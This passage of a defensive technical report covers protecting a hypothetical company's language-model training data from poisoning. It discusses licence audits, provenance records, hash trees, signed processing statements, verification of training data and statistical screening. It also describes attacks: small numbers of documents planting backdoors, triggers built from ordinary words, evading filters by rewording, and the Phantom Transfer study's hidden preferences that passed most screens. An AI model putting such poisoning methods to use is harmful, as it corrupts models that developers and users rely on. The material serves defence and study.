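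A format is of little use unless people fill it in accurately. The most thorough check of this remains the 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues, which covered 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, they gathered every licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and elsewhere, then looked for one that its creators had applied to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. Licences are a fair test of record-keeping because they are short, public and legally important.

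GitHub listed no licence for 72 per cent of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70 per cent and Hugging Face for 69 per cent. After their own search, Mahari and colleagues still had no licence for 31 per cent. Most of the missing information existed elsewhere, as 894 of the 1,289 datasets without a licence on Hugging Face turned out to have one.

Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 datasets, and the audit's full results show that 309 of those, or 54 per cent, were in a different category from the one the researchers assigned. The 66 per cent given in the audit's introduction also counts missing licences. In 164 cases, Hugging Face showed a licence permitting commercial use where the researchers could find none from the dataset's authors. In another 122, it showed commercial use as permitted although the authors had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues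 think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

Origins were harder to recover than licences. Volunteers read about 500 papers to trace the text in these datasets to its original sources, and 7 per cent of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators had not identified. The researchers say that each round of repackaging makes the original source harder to find. A developer who found a poisoned example in one of these datasets would often have had trouble tracing it, though the findings don't show that any of the datasets were poisoned.

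The audit covered popular datasets, and obscure ones are probably documented worse. *No Language Data Left Behind* (2025), a study of Chinese, Japanese and Korean datasets on Hugging Face, found that documentation deteriorated beyond about the 700th dataset, where downloads fell below 100. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) counted 570,802 datasets across the whole site on 1 December 2025. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which converted thousands of the site's descriptions into a standard form, also found them inconsistent and sparse. These newer studies suggest that the problem persists, but they did not check records against the original sources, as the 2023 audit did.

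### Whether provenance reduces poisoning

Cryptographic provenance records would help protect training data against tampering, but a harmful page is still unsafe to train on even if its record is accurate. Provenance is nonetheless often presented as a defence against poisoning. For example, *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) proposes using such records to ensure the integrity of training data.

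The case for provenance as an aid to investigation is stronger. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a method for tracing one example of a model's misbehaviour to the training examples responsible. Investigators can then use provenance logs to find where those examples came from. Xue's program took 80 milliseconds to find every record linked to one author among 220,000. *DebugLM* (2026) builds the record into the model by training it on source tags, so that in a debugging mode it can identify the dataset behind an answer. Finding the source does not undo the damage. After Xue used exact lists of contributors' records to make a model forget them, the model could still reconstruct at least half of the answers in those records from partial prompts.

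A few experiments have tested whether provenance can also stop poison before training. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, grouped training examples by origin, such as the sensor that had sent them. They trained one model on all the data and another without a particular group *G*, and discarded the group if

accuracy without *G* > accuracy with *G*,

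measured on examples they already trusted. Judging a source's examples together makes a small harmful effect easier to see than judging them one at a time.

In one test, two of twelve devices sent only poisoned data, which made up 200 of the 1,000 examples and cut accuracy by about 20 per cent. The defence recovered almost all of the loss when it had 280 trusted examples to measure against, but did not help when it had fewer than 120. It worked less well when each device supplied only 50 examples. With 30 per cent of devices compromised, it raised accuracy from 50 to 73 per cent, whereas Baracaldo and colleagues got 93 per cent by removing all the poison. It lowered accuracy from 86 to 83 per cent when 10 per cent of devices were compromised, apparently because it threw out honest devices' data.

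Provenance also helped in a small simulation where no trusted examples were available. Removing a bad source from only the training data seemed to reduce accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the test data still contained poison from that source. Removing the source from both raised accuracy to 93 per cent. If Fernhill suspects writer 37, it should therefore remove that writer's examples from its test data too, which it can do only if it recorded who wrote each one.

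These experiments used small classifiers, and the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so the comparison would give Fernhill no reason to discard the examples of the writer who planted it. The researchers also assumed that nobody could falsify the provenance records, and their compromised devices sent only poisoned data, whereas a dishonest writer could hide 90 bad examples among 430 good ones. The method also needs an extra training run for every source. Fernhill might manage 100 fine-tuning runs, one for each writer, but not 5 million pretraining runs, one for each domain.

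No published experiment appears to have measured whether provenance records reduce the poisoning of a large language model's training data. Anyone designing one could borrow from *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies poison in the stored memories of AI agents. If an experimenter labels all the poison "untrusted" and everything else "trusted", the label identifies the poison perfectly, which never happens in practice. The study therefore also labels a fifth of the irrelevant but harmless material as untrusted. In a separate test without poison, it labels the passages that contain the right answers as untrusted, to measure what a system loses by distrusting good information. A provenance defence for web text would also lose good information, because many sound pages have no known author.

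### Authoritative sources and consensus

Knowing where data came from helps only if the developer can decide whether to trust the source. NSA and its partners advise developers to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible", but this is possible only to a small extent for pretraining. Spending one minute judging each of Fernhill's 5 million domains would take one person about 40 working years. Those judgements would not cover comments on the sites, or what a new owner might publish after a domain lapsed. Using only sources that everyone recognises would be quicker but would leave too little text. Wikipedia would supply only about 174 million of the 260 billion tokens Fernhill needs.

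In its discussion of crawled data, however, the same guidance sheet calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends looking for agreement between sources instead. Both pieces of advice make sense if they apply to different stages. Fernhill can't select 5 million authoritative sources, but it can choose who writes its 52,000 fine-tuning examples, where fewer than 100 bad ones may be enough for a backdoor. It could also reserve text from agricultural colleges and reputable publishers for the end of pretraining, when clean data seems to be most effective against a backdoor.

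Consensus is harder to apply to text than to the captioned pictures in the sheet's example. Most good pages are unique, so a rule that kept only passages found on many sites would discard most original writing. Developers also remove duplicates during processing, so Fernhill would have to count the sites carrying a passage before it deleted the copies. Comparing claims instead of passages would be fairer, but Fernhill would need a program that could recognise the same claim in different words across 260 million documents. Comparing claims would also preserve popular mistakes, such as the advice to paint pruning cuts with sealant, which gardeners have long repeated and arborists now generally discourage.

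Provenance can make consensus more reliable by showing whether sources are independent. If twenty domains recommend the same fungicide and their records show that one company registered them all in the same week, Fernhill should count them as one source. Domain owners can hide their identities, so this check will miss a careful attacker, but it makes the simplest version of the attack less effective. It would be most practical for a few sensitive subjects, such as pesticides and poisonous plants, where false advice could cause injury and Fernhill could afford to have a person review the disagreements.

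NSA and its partners recommend that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. For a company of Fernhill's size, that would probably mean building on another developer's pretrained model and relying on that developer's account of where the model's training data came from.

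## Protecting data from change in storage and processing

Fernhill's provenance records describe its data on the day it arrived. Training may start months later, after a dozen programs and several engineers have handled the files, so someone must be able to check whether the data has changed. SP 800-218A asks for this under PS.1.2 and PW.3.1 without saying how to do it, but the sheet by NSA and its partners explains much of the method.

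### From the first download to the training run

Fernhill should hash its data on the machine that receives it, as soon as it arrives, because later hash checks can't detect a change made before the first hash. It should hash each page as Common Crawl saved it and, separately, the text it extracts from the page. If it hashed only the text, an upgrade to the extraction software could alter millions of documents at once and hide any tampering among them.

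An engineer then signs a manifest, a list of all the files with their hashes. One signature covers every file, because changing a file changes its hash, and changing a listed hash invalidates the signature. Anyone who later revises the data signs the revision in the same way. NSA and its partners recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. These are sensible for the 52,000 purchased examples, which Fernhill may need as evidence years from now, and less urgent for a crawl that it will replace in six months.

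The safest access rule is that no person can change a stored file. The download program can add files but not overwrite them, each processing program reads from one folder and writes to another, and the training program can only read. Many storage services have a write-once setting that blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period. The signing key and the change log belong on systems that the storage administrators don't control. Otherwise an intruder with one stolen password could alter a document, sign a new manifest and erase the log entry. SP 800-218A similarly recommends storing model weights separately from training data, and reward models separately from both.

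Some changes are legitimate, such as correcting a dangerous answer about pesticides. Fernhill records each one in an append-only log, as NSA and its partners recommend. Each entry can hold the data's old and new hashes, who made the change and why, and a hash of the previous entry. Editing or deleting an old entry then breaks the link to the next one. Someone who controlled the whole log could still rebuild it from that point, so Fernhill should send the latest hash to an outsider every day, perhaps its auditor. A rebuilt log would not match the hash the auditor holds.

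NSA and its partners acknowledge that a developer may need to delete old material, which is difficult in a ledger that does not allow deletion. Storing the text separately from the log solves most of the problem. Fernhill erases the document, keeps its hash and logs the erasure.

According to the sheet, the developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. A valid certificate or signature only shows that the manifest is genuine, so Fernhill must also recompute the hashes from the stored files. At one gigabyte a second, hashing its 520 GB of tokens would take about nine minutes. But a run that lasts weeks reads its data gradually, so an intruder could alter a file after the check and before the training program reads it. Fernhill can detect such a change by having the training program hash each file as it loads. If the corpus is split into 1,000 files, each check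 takes about half a second.

If verification fails, NSA and its partners tell developers to stop training and audit the whole database. The cause will more often be a faulty disk or a forgotten maintenance job than an intruder, and engineers with expensive processors standing idle will want to override the alarm. Fernhill could require approval from someone outside the training team to restart the run. It also needs a fast way to identify which documents changed.

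### One hash for a billion records

If Fernhill hashed its corpus as a single file, a mismatch would reveal only that something among 260 million documents was different. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, gives the same protection and also locates the change. For four documents A, B, C and D, Fernhill hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains:

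root = H( H( H(A) + H(B) ) + H( H(C) + H(D) ) ),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and + means joining two hashes end to end. Changing any document changes the root.

To check document C against the root, a person needs C and two hashes, H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. With these, they can recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the check, so a tree of *n* documents needs about log₂ *n* hashes. Since 2³⁰ is just over a billion, thirty hashes are enough to check one document among a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes.

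Fernhill's 260 million documents fit in a tree with 28 levels, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million. Storing every hash in the tree takes about 17 GB, or 3 per cent of the space the documents' tokens occupy. After a failed check, an engineer rebuilds the tree from the stored documents and compares it with the saved one from the top down. If one document has changed, only one of the two hashes below the root will differ, and the engineer can follow the differing hash at each level to reach the altered document in 28 steps. Finding 250 altered documents takes at most 7,000 steps.

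The root is only 32 bytes, so it is the natural thing to sign, log and send to the auditor. Fernhill can also use the tree to show an outsider that a particular document was in the corpus without handing over the other 260 million.

### When processing changes the hashes

Developers filter, deduplicate, tokenise and shuffle data before training on it, and each step produces a file that no longer matches the signed root. This mismatch is expected, but an intruder's edit would also cause one, and comparing hashes can't show whether the cause was processing or tampering.

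Fernhill therefore needs a signed statement for each step that records the root of the input, the root of the output, the hash and settings of the program, any random seed, and the person or service that ran it. The input root in each statement must equal the output root in the one before, so that an investigator can trace the training file back to the download.

| Step | Effect on the hashes | How to check the statement |
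|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Surviving documents keep their hashes; the root changes | Look up every survivor in the input tree, and rerun the filter on a sample of rejected documents |
| Removing duplicates | The same | Look up every survivor, and confirm that each removed document has a surviving near-copy |
| Tokenising | Every hash changes | Run the same program again and compare the roots |
| Shuffling | Documents keep their hashes; the root changes with their order | Repeat the shuffle with the recorded seed |

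Each statement is only a claim by whoever signed it, so the last column matters. Looking up the documents that survived a filter would expose any that someone had added during the step, but it would not reveal that the filter had dropped every page critical of one fungicide. Rerunning a step is a stronger test, but it doesn't always give an identical result. When many machines remove duplicates together, which of two near-copies survives may depend on timing. A language model that rewrites pages may produce a different word because of tiny numerical differences between processors. Fernhill should save the output of such steps because it may not be able to reproduce it.

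The order of the shuffled documents also needs protection, because clean text seems to weaken a backdoor more when it comes last in training. An intruder who could only reorder documents might still move Fernhill's most trusted text away from the end.

### Tools borrowed from software

Software developers already sign statements of this kind. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification now in version 1.2, grades how well a producer can account for how it made a piece of software. On its build scale, level 1 requires an attestation that the producer built the package as expected. At level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the attestation, and at level 3 the service is also hardened against tampering. A Fernhill engineer filtering the corpus on a laptop and writing up the result would correspond roughly to level 1. A central service that ran the filter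 and signed the statement automatically would be closer to level 2.

SLSA records where, when and how someone produced a file, in a format defined within in-toto, a broader framework for signed claims about software. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that a project's owner can use in-toto to specify who may carry out each step and in what order, and that recipients can check the signed claims against those rules. Fernhill could require, for instance, that the duplicate remover run after the filter and under a different account. The format suits data processing because a filter turns inputs into an output, much as a software build does. But the SLSA levels grade the process without assessing its inputs, so a level 3 service that filtered a poisoned crawl would produce a valid attestation even if the resulting corpus was still poisoned.

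The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing finished models. According to OpenSSF, one signature covers a manifest of file hashes, and the files can include weights, settings and datasets. A signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a public service that issues signing credentials and logs their use, according to the project page. The signature shows that a bundle has not changed since its release, but it does not link the dataset in the bundle to the crawl it came from.

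This work has focused on models first and datasets second. Google (2025), which helped develop the format, listed datasets among its future goals when it announced the signing tool, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* called trusted provenance for machine learning workflows a future step. A talk at SciPy (2025) showed how to put datasets and models in one manifest. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model hub and Google's Kaggle had adopted the format for models. Fernhill could sign its datasets this way today, though it would probably have to persuade its suppliers to do the same.

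Content credentials are another option. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests storing a dataset's hash in a credential or, if the dataset has several files, listing each file as an "ingredient". The guidance presents the hash as a way to verify that a poisoning attack has not modified the dataset, but the hash can reveal only changes made after the producer computed it.

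### What hash checks block, and what they discard

Hash checks are most effective against split-view poisoning, in which the new owner of a lapsed domain replaces pictures on the dataset's list. Carlini and colleagues call the protection perfect, which is fair as long as the original picture was harmless, the list is genuine and someone runs the check.

People often skipped checking hashes. Of the ten datasets in the study, only two, both old sets of faces, originally came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download programs for each of the two and found one program per dataset that could verify the hashes. One of those required the user to run a separate script. The researchers later added an optional hash check to the tool that accounted for 75 per cent of requests to the domains they had bought.

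The check also discards a lot of harmless data. The researchers had kept the original pictures from CC-3M, a collection that Google released in 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the same links again. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have rejected 62 per cent of the pictures still available and left the developer with a third of the original collection. A website can cause a mismatch by compressing, cropping or resizing a picture, or by replacing it with a sharper copy. If the website moves the picture to a new address, the developer loses it before any check.

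Almost none of the 1.8 million changes can have been attacks, since the researchers searched the collection and found no poisoning. Even if an attacker had spent $1,000 on lapsed domains and replaced about 2,600 pictures, the check would have discarded nearly 700 harmless pictures for every poisoned one.

A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints, would keep most of the resized copies. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its fingerprint resembles the original's. A developer could instead set the mismatched pictures aside and screen them as if they had come from an unknown source. It could also keep its own copies of the pictures it accepts and use them in later training runs. The stored files should not change, so the developer would lose pictures to mismatches only once.

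All of this assumes that the list's maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same list. An intruder in the maintainer's systems could send one developer a version with different links and matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues propose publishing the links, captions and hashes in a public log, like the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. Developers could then find out if they had received different lists.

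### The cost of signing every step

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype that automates most of the chain. It hashes each step's inputs and outputs, signs a statement that includes the hash of the previous statement, and stores the signed statement in an append-only log built as a hash tree. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps other programs out and can sign a report of the code it is running. Before each step, the system checks who signed the inputs, whether their hashes match the expected values and whether their history is complete.

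The researchers fine-tuned two small models this way, which increased training time by less than 8 per cent, mainly because the system had to produce records. Reusing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. These are preliminary figures from Intel, which makes the trusted hardware the prototype used, and the paper does not break them down by workload. Fernhill's percentage increase in training time could be lower, because a long pretraining run does far more calculation for each file it reads, or higher if the system had to collect signed reports from thousands of machines.

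Most of the arithmetic in training takes place on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for verifying them is limited. Their system's hardware protection covers data on its way to the graphics processor but offers less assurance about what happens there.

### Testing whether a model came from the declared data

A complete chain of signed statements ends at the training file, so an outsider may still doubt that the developer trained the model on that file and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests for this. The developer gives a verifier its data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training), and the verifier looks for signs that each checkpoint came from the data listed for it.

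One test relies on short-term memory. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers measure

memorisation = average loss of *W* on unseen documents − loss of *W* on *d*,

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a text. On average, memorisation peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document and fades afterwards. If a developer invented a checkpoint, the peak is missing.

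Another safeguard derives the random seed for training from the data:

seed = H( H(*d*₁) + H(*d*₂) + … + H(*d*ₐ) + *r* ),

where *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents and *r* is a random number chosen by the developer. The seed determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document produces a completely different order, so a developer can't train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same checkpoints.

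Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. The new tests sampled 1 per cent of the documents and used 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training. They distinguished stretches of training that the developer had reported truthfully from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the listed data.

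Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent of program code to one of the 18 stretches, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the parameters had moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining it from the previous checkpoint exposed the difference. Rerunning two stretches at random would take an extra 11 per cent of the original computing and give the verifier an 11 per cent chance of picking the altered one.

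The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested would amount to about 720,000 documents in one eighteenth of Fernhill's corpus, whereas 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. They say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It is better suited to catching a developer that hid a large part of its training data. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's confidential data and weights.

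Cryptographers are working on stronger guarantees with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove to another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a proof that a developer produced a model by running a stated training program on a particular starting model and a dataset whose fingerprint the developer fixed in advance. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to link a model's individual answers to a dataset that an authority signed.

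Generating the proofs takes a long time, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes step-by-step proof as impractical for large language models at present. It reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, even if each step were no harder to prove than one for VGG-11. A more realistic place to start is fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which is the main target of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*.

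Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how a finished model performs instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof does not show which data produced the model. Even a full proof of training would not rule out poisoning, because a model honestly trained on poisoned data would pass.

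### Changes that pass every check

Repeating the hash check will not flag data that was already harmful when Fernhill first hashed it. The integrity log will contain an entry for the data's arrival, followed by many successful verifications. If a later investigation identifies the harmful data, Fernhill can use the log to find which training runs used it.

Crawled pages are a particular problem because many have no earlier version, so the first hash records whatever was there on the day of the crawl. Where an earlier copy exists, the log will show that the page has changed, but Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much an honest update can alter a page. A more useful warning might be the same sentence appearing on thousands of unrelated sites between two crawls, although Fernhill would have to search for this.

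Changes by an authorised insider are easier to trace. If an engineer with permission to correct answers inserts bad ones, every signature is valid, but the log records who made each change and when. Reviewers can look for edits without a stated request, edits to documents outside the person's usual work, or a burst of edits just before a training run. They may never notice an engineer who makes a few plausible but bad corrections each week, so a second person should approve changes to small, influential sets like the purchased examples.

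The insider's best opportunity to change the data is before the first hash, when a change leaves no entry. Fernhill can check the crawled text by downloading a sample of the archive again from a different account and comparing the copies. The contracting firm can send its own hash of the purchased examples through a separate channel.

Someone who steals a signing key can produce changes that look like the owner's work. The log may show an unfamiliar machine or an odd hour, but the owner can spot a forgery most reliably because she knows what she signed. Fernhill could send each signer a weekly list of the changes made under her name. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that organisations manage their keys well, so their system offers little help against a stolen key. The thief can backdate a forged entry but can't add it to the part of the log covered by hashes that Fernhill has already sent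 to its auditor, so Fernhill can still trust the entries from before the theft.

An intruder might also leave the data's hashes alone and alter the program that checks them so that it always reports success. The log would then show no failures, not even the usual ones from faulty disks. NIST SP 800-218A recommends verifying the security of development tools as often as the risk warrants. An engineer can easily test this program once a month by giving it a file with one altered letter and confirming that the training run stops.

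## Screening data for poison before training

Hashes and logs can show that a page has changed since Fernhill saved it, but not whether it was already harmful when saved. To check for that, Fernhill has to examine the text, as PW.3.1 recommends. NSA and its partners don't prescribe a method for web-scale data because, they say, research is moving too fast. They call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

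Every screening method works only if poisoned text differs from clean text in a way a program can measure. An attacker who knows what the program measures can try to remove that difference.

### What each method measures

Quality and language filters measure how closely a page resembles good writing. They would probably catch a page that is mostly gibberish, but the planted comments described earlier passed them about as often as ordinary comments did.

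Deduplication measures repetition, so it also covers PW.3.1's request to look for homogeneity. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, a program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculates

similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either.

Comparing every pair among 260 million documents would take about 34 quadrillion comparisons, so the program makes a short numerical summary of each document and compares only the likely matches. This method works well for finding copied pages but poorly for finding planted comments. Two 1,000-word pages that share only a 37-word comment are less than 2 per cent similar, and developers typically set the threshold for removal at around 80 per cent. Fernhill would have to search separately for passages repeated across otherwise different pages, and an attacker could evade that search by rewording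 each copy.

Word-frequency checks look for words that are unusually common. For each word *w*, the program calculates

ratio(*w*) = share of *w* in the suspect data / share of *w* in trusted reference data,

with a small constant added to the denominator in case the reference data lacks the word. It then removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, set the threshold so that the check would flag no more than 5 per cent of a clean public dataset. They tried it on a known backdoor whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick", and it found every poisoned example without a false alarm.

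That result would be hard to repeat on web text, which is full of misspellings, surnames and product codes that no reference collection contains. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as "purple trowel Tuesday", would also go undetected, because 250 extra uses of "purple" would not noticeably change the word's frequency in 260 billion tokens.

A language model can judge text by its meaning. The judge that Draganov and colleagues built first read up to 1,000 random examples and described any suspicious themes, then went through the whole dataset and removed examples that matched them. The first stage can miss rare poison. If 90 of Fernhill's 52,000 purchased examples were poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than two of them on average and would have an 18 per cent chance of containing none. With 250 poisoned documents in the web text, the chance of seeing one would be about one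 in a thousand. Fernhill therefore has to tell the judge in advance what to look for when poison is rare.

Judging also takes a lot of computing. As a rule of thumb, running a model over a text takes a third of the computing needed to train a model of the same size on it. A judge a tenth the size of Fernhill's model would add about 3 per cent to the computing needed for pretraining, and one of equal size would add a third. A sensible compromise is to run filters that need little computing on everything, and use a capable judge on all the purchased examples and on web pages about sensitive subjects such as pesticides.

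Paraphrasing does not require detecting poison, because a language model rewrites every document. Rewriting tends to remove strange strings but preserve false claims, as discussed in the section on exposure.

### Outliers in a model's internal representations

A model converts each text into long lists of numbers, called representations or embeddings, and texts that the model treats alike get similar lists. Poisoned examples may therefore have different representations from sound ones even when their wording looks normal. Tran, Li and Madry based a 2018 method called spectral signatures on this idea. Li and colleagues class it among defences that clean the data before training, although it begins by training a model on the suspect data.

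1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Sort the examples into groups that ought to be alike, such as all the pictures with the same label.
3. Run each example through the model and record its representation, *r*.
4. Calculate the group's average representation, *m*, and subtract it from each *r*.
5. Find the direction, *v*, along which the group varies most.
6. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction: score = ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)².
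7. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually somewhat more than the number of poisoned ones expected, and train a new model on the rest.

The method works if the poisoned examples lie far enough from the rest to stretch the group in their direction. Suppose that sound examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, that poison makes up a share *ε* of the group, and that it lies *δ* units away. The variance in the direction of the poison is then

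1 + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*².

The table applies this to three groups in Fernhill's data, with the poison 10 units away.

| Group | Share poisoned | Variance in the poison's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90 poisoned examples among one writer's 520 | 17.3% | 15.3 |
| 90 among all 52,000 purchased examples | 0.17% | 1.17 |
| 250 documents among 260 million | 0.0001% | 1.0001 |

The poison is obvious in the first group. In the second, ordinary differences between questions about roses and those about lawns would probably make it hard to detect. In the web text, poison would have to lie more than 1,000 units away to double the variance. Real representations are less tidy, but the calculation shows why Fernhill should examine each writer's work separately.

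Text for language models also lacks the labels that make pictures easy to group. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that defences developed for classifiers do not carry over to some uses of language models. But it reports that CUBE, which clusters examples by their representations, can work well when the trigger is a change in writing style.

Anomaly detection performed less well in an experiment on crowdsourced data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 sound ones from a set of mathematics problems. The researchers applied three anomaly detectors to the instructions, the responses and both together, and also tried a language model as a judge of quality. They set the detectors to flag 2 per cent of the examples because they knew that about 2 per cent were poisoned,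 which a real developer would not know. Most configurations still found no poison. The best missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison and flagging nothing else.

### When one document in a million is poisoned

When poison is rare, even a good detector can flag far more sound documents than poisoned ones. Suppose Fernhill's web text contains 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the poisoned documents (its recall) and 0.1 per cent of the sound ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 sound ones, and leave 25 poisoned documents in the corpus.

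In general, if a share *p* of the documents is poisoned, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of flagged documents that really are poisoned is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that is 0.09 per cent, or one in about 1,160.

If Fernhill discards everything the detector flags, it loses a thousandth of its text and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But some subjects might lose much more than others. If the detector tends to flag anything about toxins, the 260,000 discarded documents could include most of what Fernhill has on poisonous plants, so an engineer should check which subjects lost the most text.

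Fernhill is too small to have people review the flagged documents. At two minutes per document, the review would take one person nearly five years. The reviewer would come across a poisoned document only about once every 39 hours of reading, and might well fail to recognise it.

An attacker can respond by planting more. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the same detector would catch 2,250 and leave 250, enough for the backdoor. If the detector catches a fraction *r* and the attacker needs *n* documents to survive, the attacker must plant *n*/(1 − *r*). An attacker who relies on comments would have to post about 65,000 of them, instead of 6,500, for 2,500 documents to reach the detector. Screening still helps somewhat, because moderators are more likely to notice a campaign ten times as large.

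Screening is much more practical for fine-tuning data. If 90 of 52,000 examples were poisoned, the detector would flag 81 of them and about 52 sound ones, and a person could check all 133 in an afternoon. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider having a person examine data, and fine-tuning data is the best place to do it. Real judges can raise many more false alarms than this detector. The uninformed judge in *Phantom Transfer* flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. At that rate, Fernhill would have about 4,000 examples to review, which is more than three weeks' work.

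Fernhill can't assume that its own detector has 90 per cent recall, but it can measure this by adding 200 harmless test documents with invented triggers or false claims, running the screen, counting how many it catches and removing the rest before training. If it caught 180, its recall on documents of that kind would probably be between 85 and 94 per cent. NSA and its partners say that dataset curators and model providers should ideally publish such evidence of how well their filters work. But a high score on known kinds of poison doesn't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who has a copy of it, tests documents privately and plants only the ones that pass.

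NSA and its partners also say that developers should not store suspicious data. That is sound advice for the folders that feed training, but if Fernhill deletes every copy of a flagged document, it loses the evidence of who planted it. Fernhill should keep a copy in separate storage that the training program can't read.

### An attack built to pass the filters

*Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues first released in February 2026 and have since revised, is the most thorough test so far of screening against an attacker who prepares for it. The attack builds on subliminal learning, which researchers discovered in 2025. They had a model with a preference for owls generate strings of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on them, and the second model developed the same preference. The transfer largely failed when the two models belonged to different families, so the threat seemed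 limited.

Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary instruction data. They took prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, and had a "teacher" model answer them. They instructed the teacher to be as concise as possible and to love a particular subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the subject. They also used a language model that had been given a description of the attack to check each remaining answer three times, and dropped any in which it detected even slight favour towards the subject.

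The surviving examples look harmless. In the set designed to promote the United Kingdom, one example pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary." The data does teach brevity, and a developer would assume that was its purpose.

The researchers fine-tuned four "student" models on the data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite country" and counted how often it named the planted subject. On average, the students named it 51 per cent of the time after training on data from a Gemma teacher, and 0.25 per cent of the time after training on clean, concise answers. The paper presents the 51 per cent as an average over 32 runs, but its tables show that it covers only the 16 runs with a Gemma teacher. Including the runs with a GPT-4.1 teacher lowers the average to about 44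 per cent. The defence tests all used data from the Gemma teacher, so 51 per cent is the right figure to compare them with.

The study tested ten defences and one control, which removed a random tenth of the examples. The "informed" versions in the table had help that no real defender would get. The informed word-frequency check compared the data with clean data from the same teacher. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, its target and examples of what to look for. The informed classifier was a small model trained on thousands of poisoned examples from the same four attacks.

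| Treatment before training | Attack success, four student models | Attack success, GPT-4.1 Mini only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 56% | 60% |
| Word frequency | 52% | 63% |
| Word frequency, informed | 53% | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 53% | 54% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 48% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | Not tested | 50% |
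| Spectral signatures | Not tested | 63% |
| SPECTRE, a more robust variant of spectral signatures | Not tested | 58% |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | Not tested | 57% |
| Classifier, informed | Not tested | 32% |

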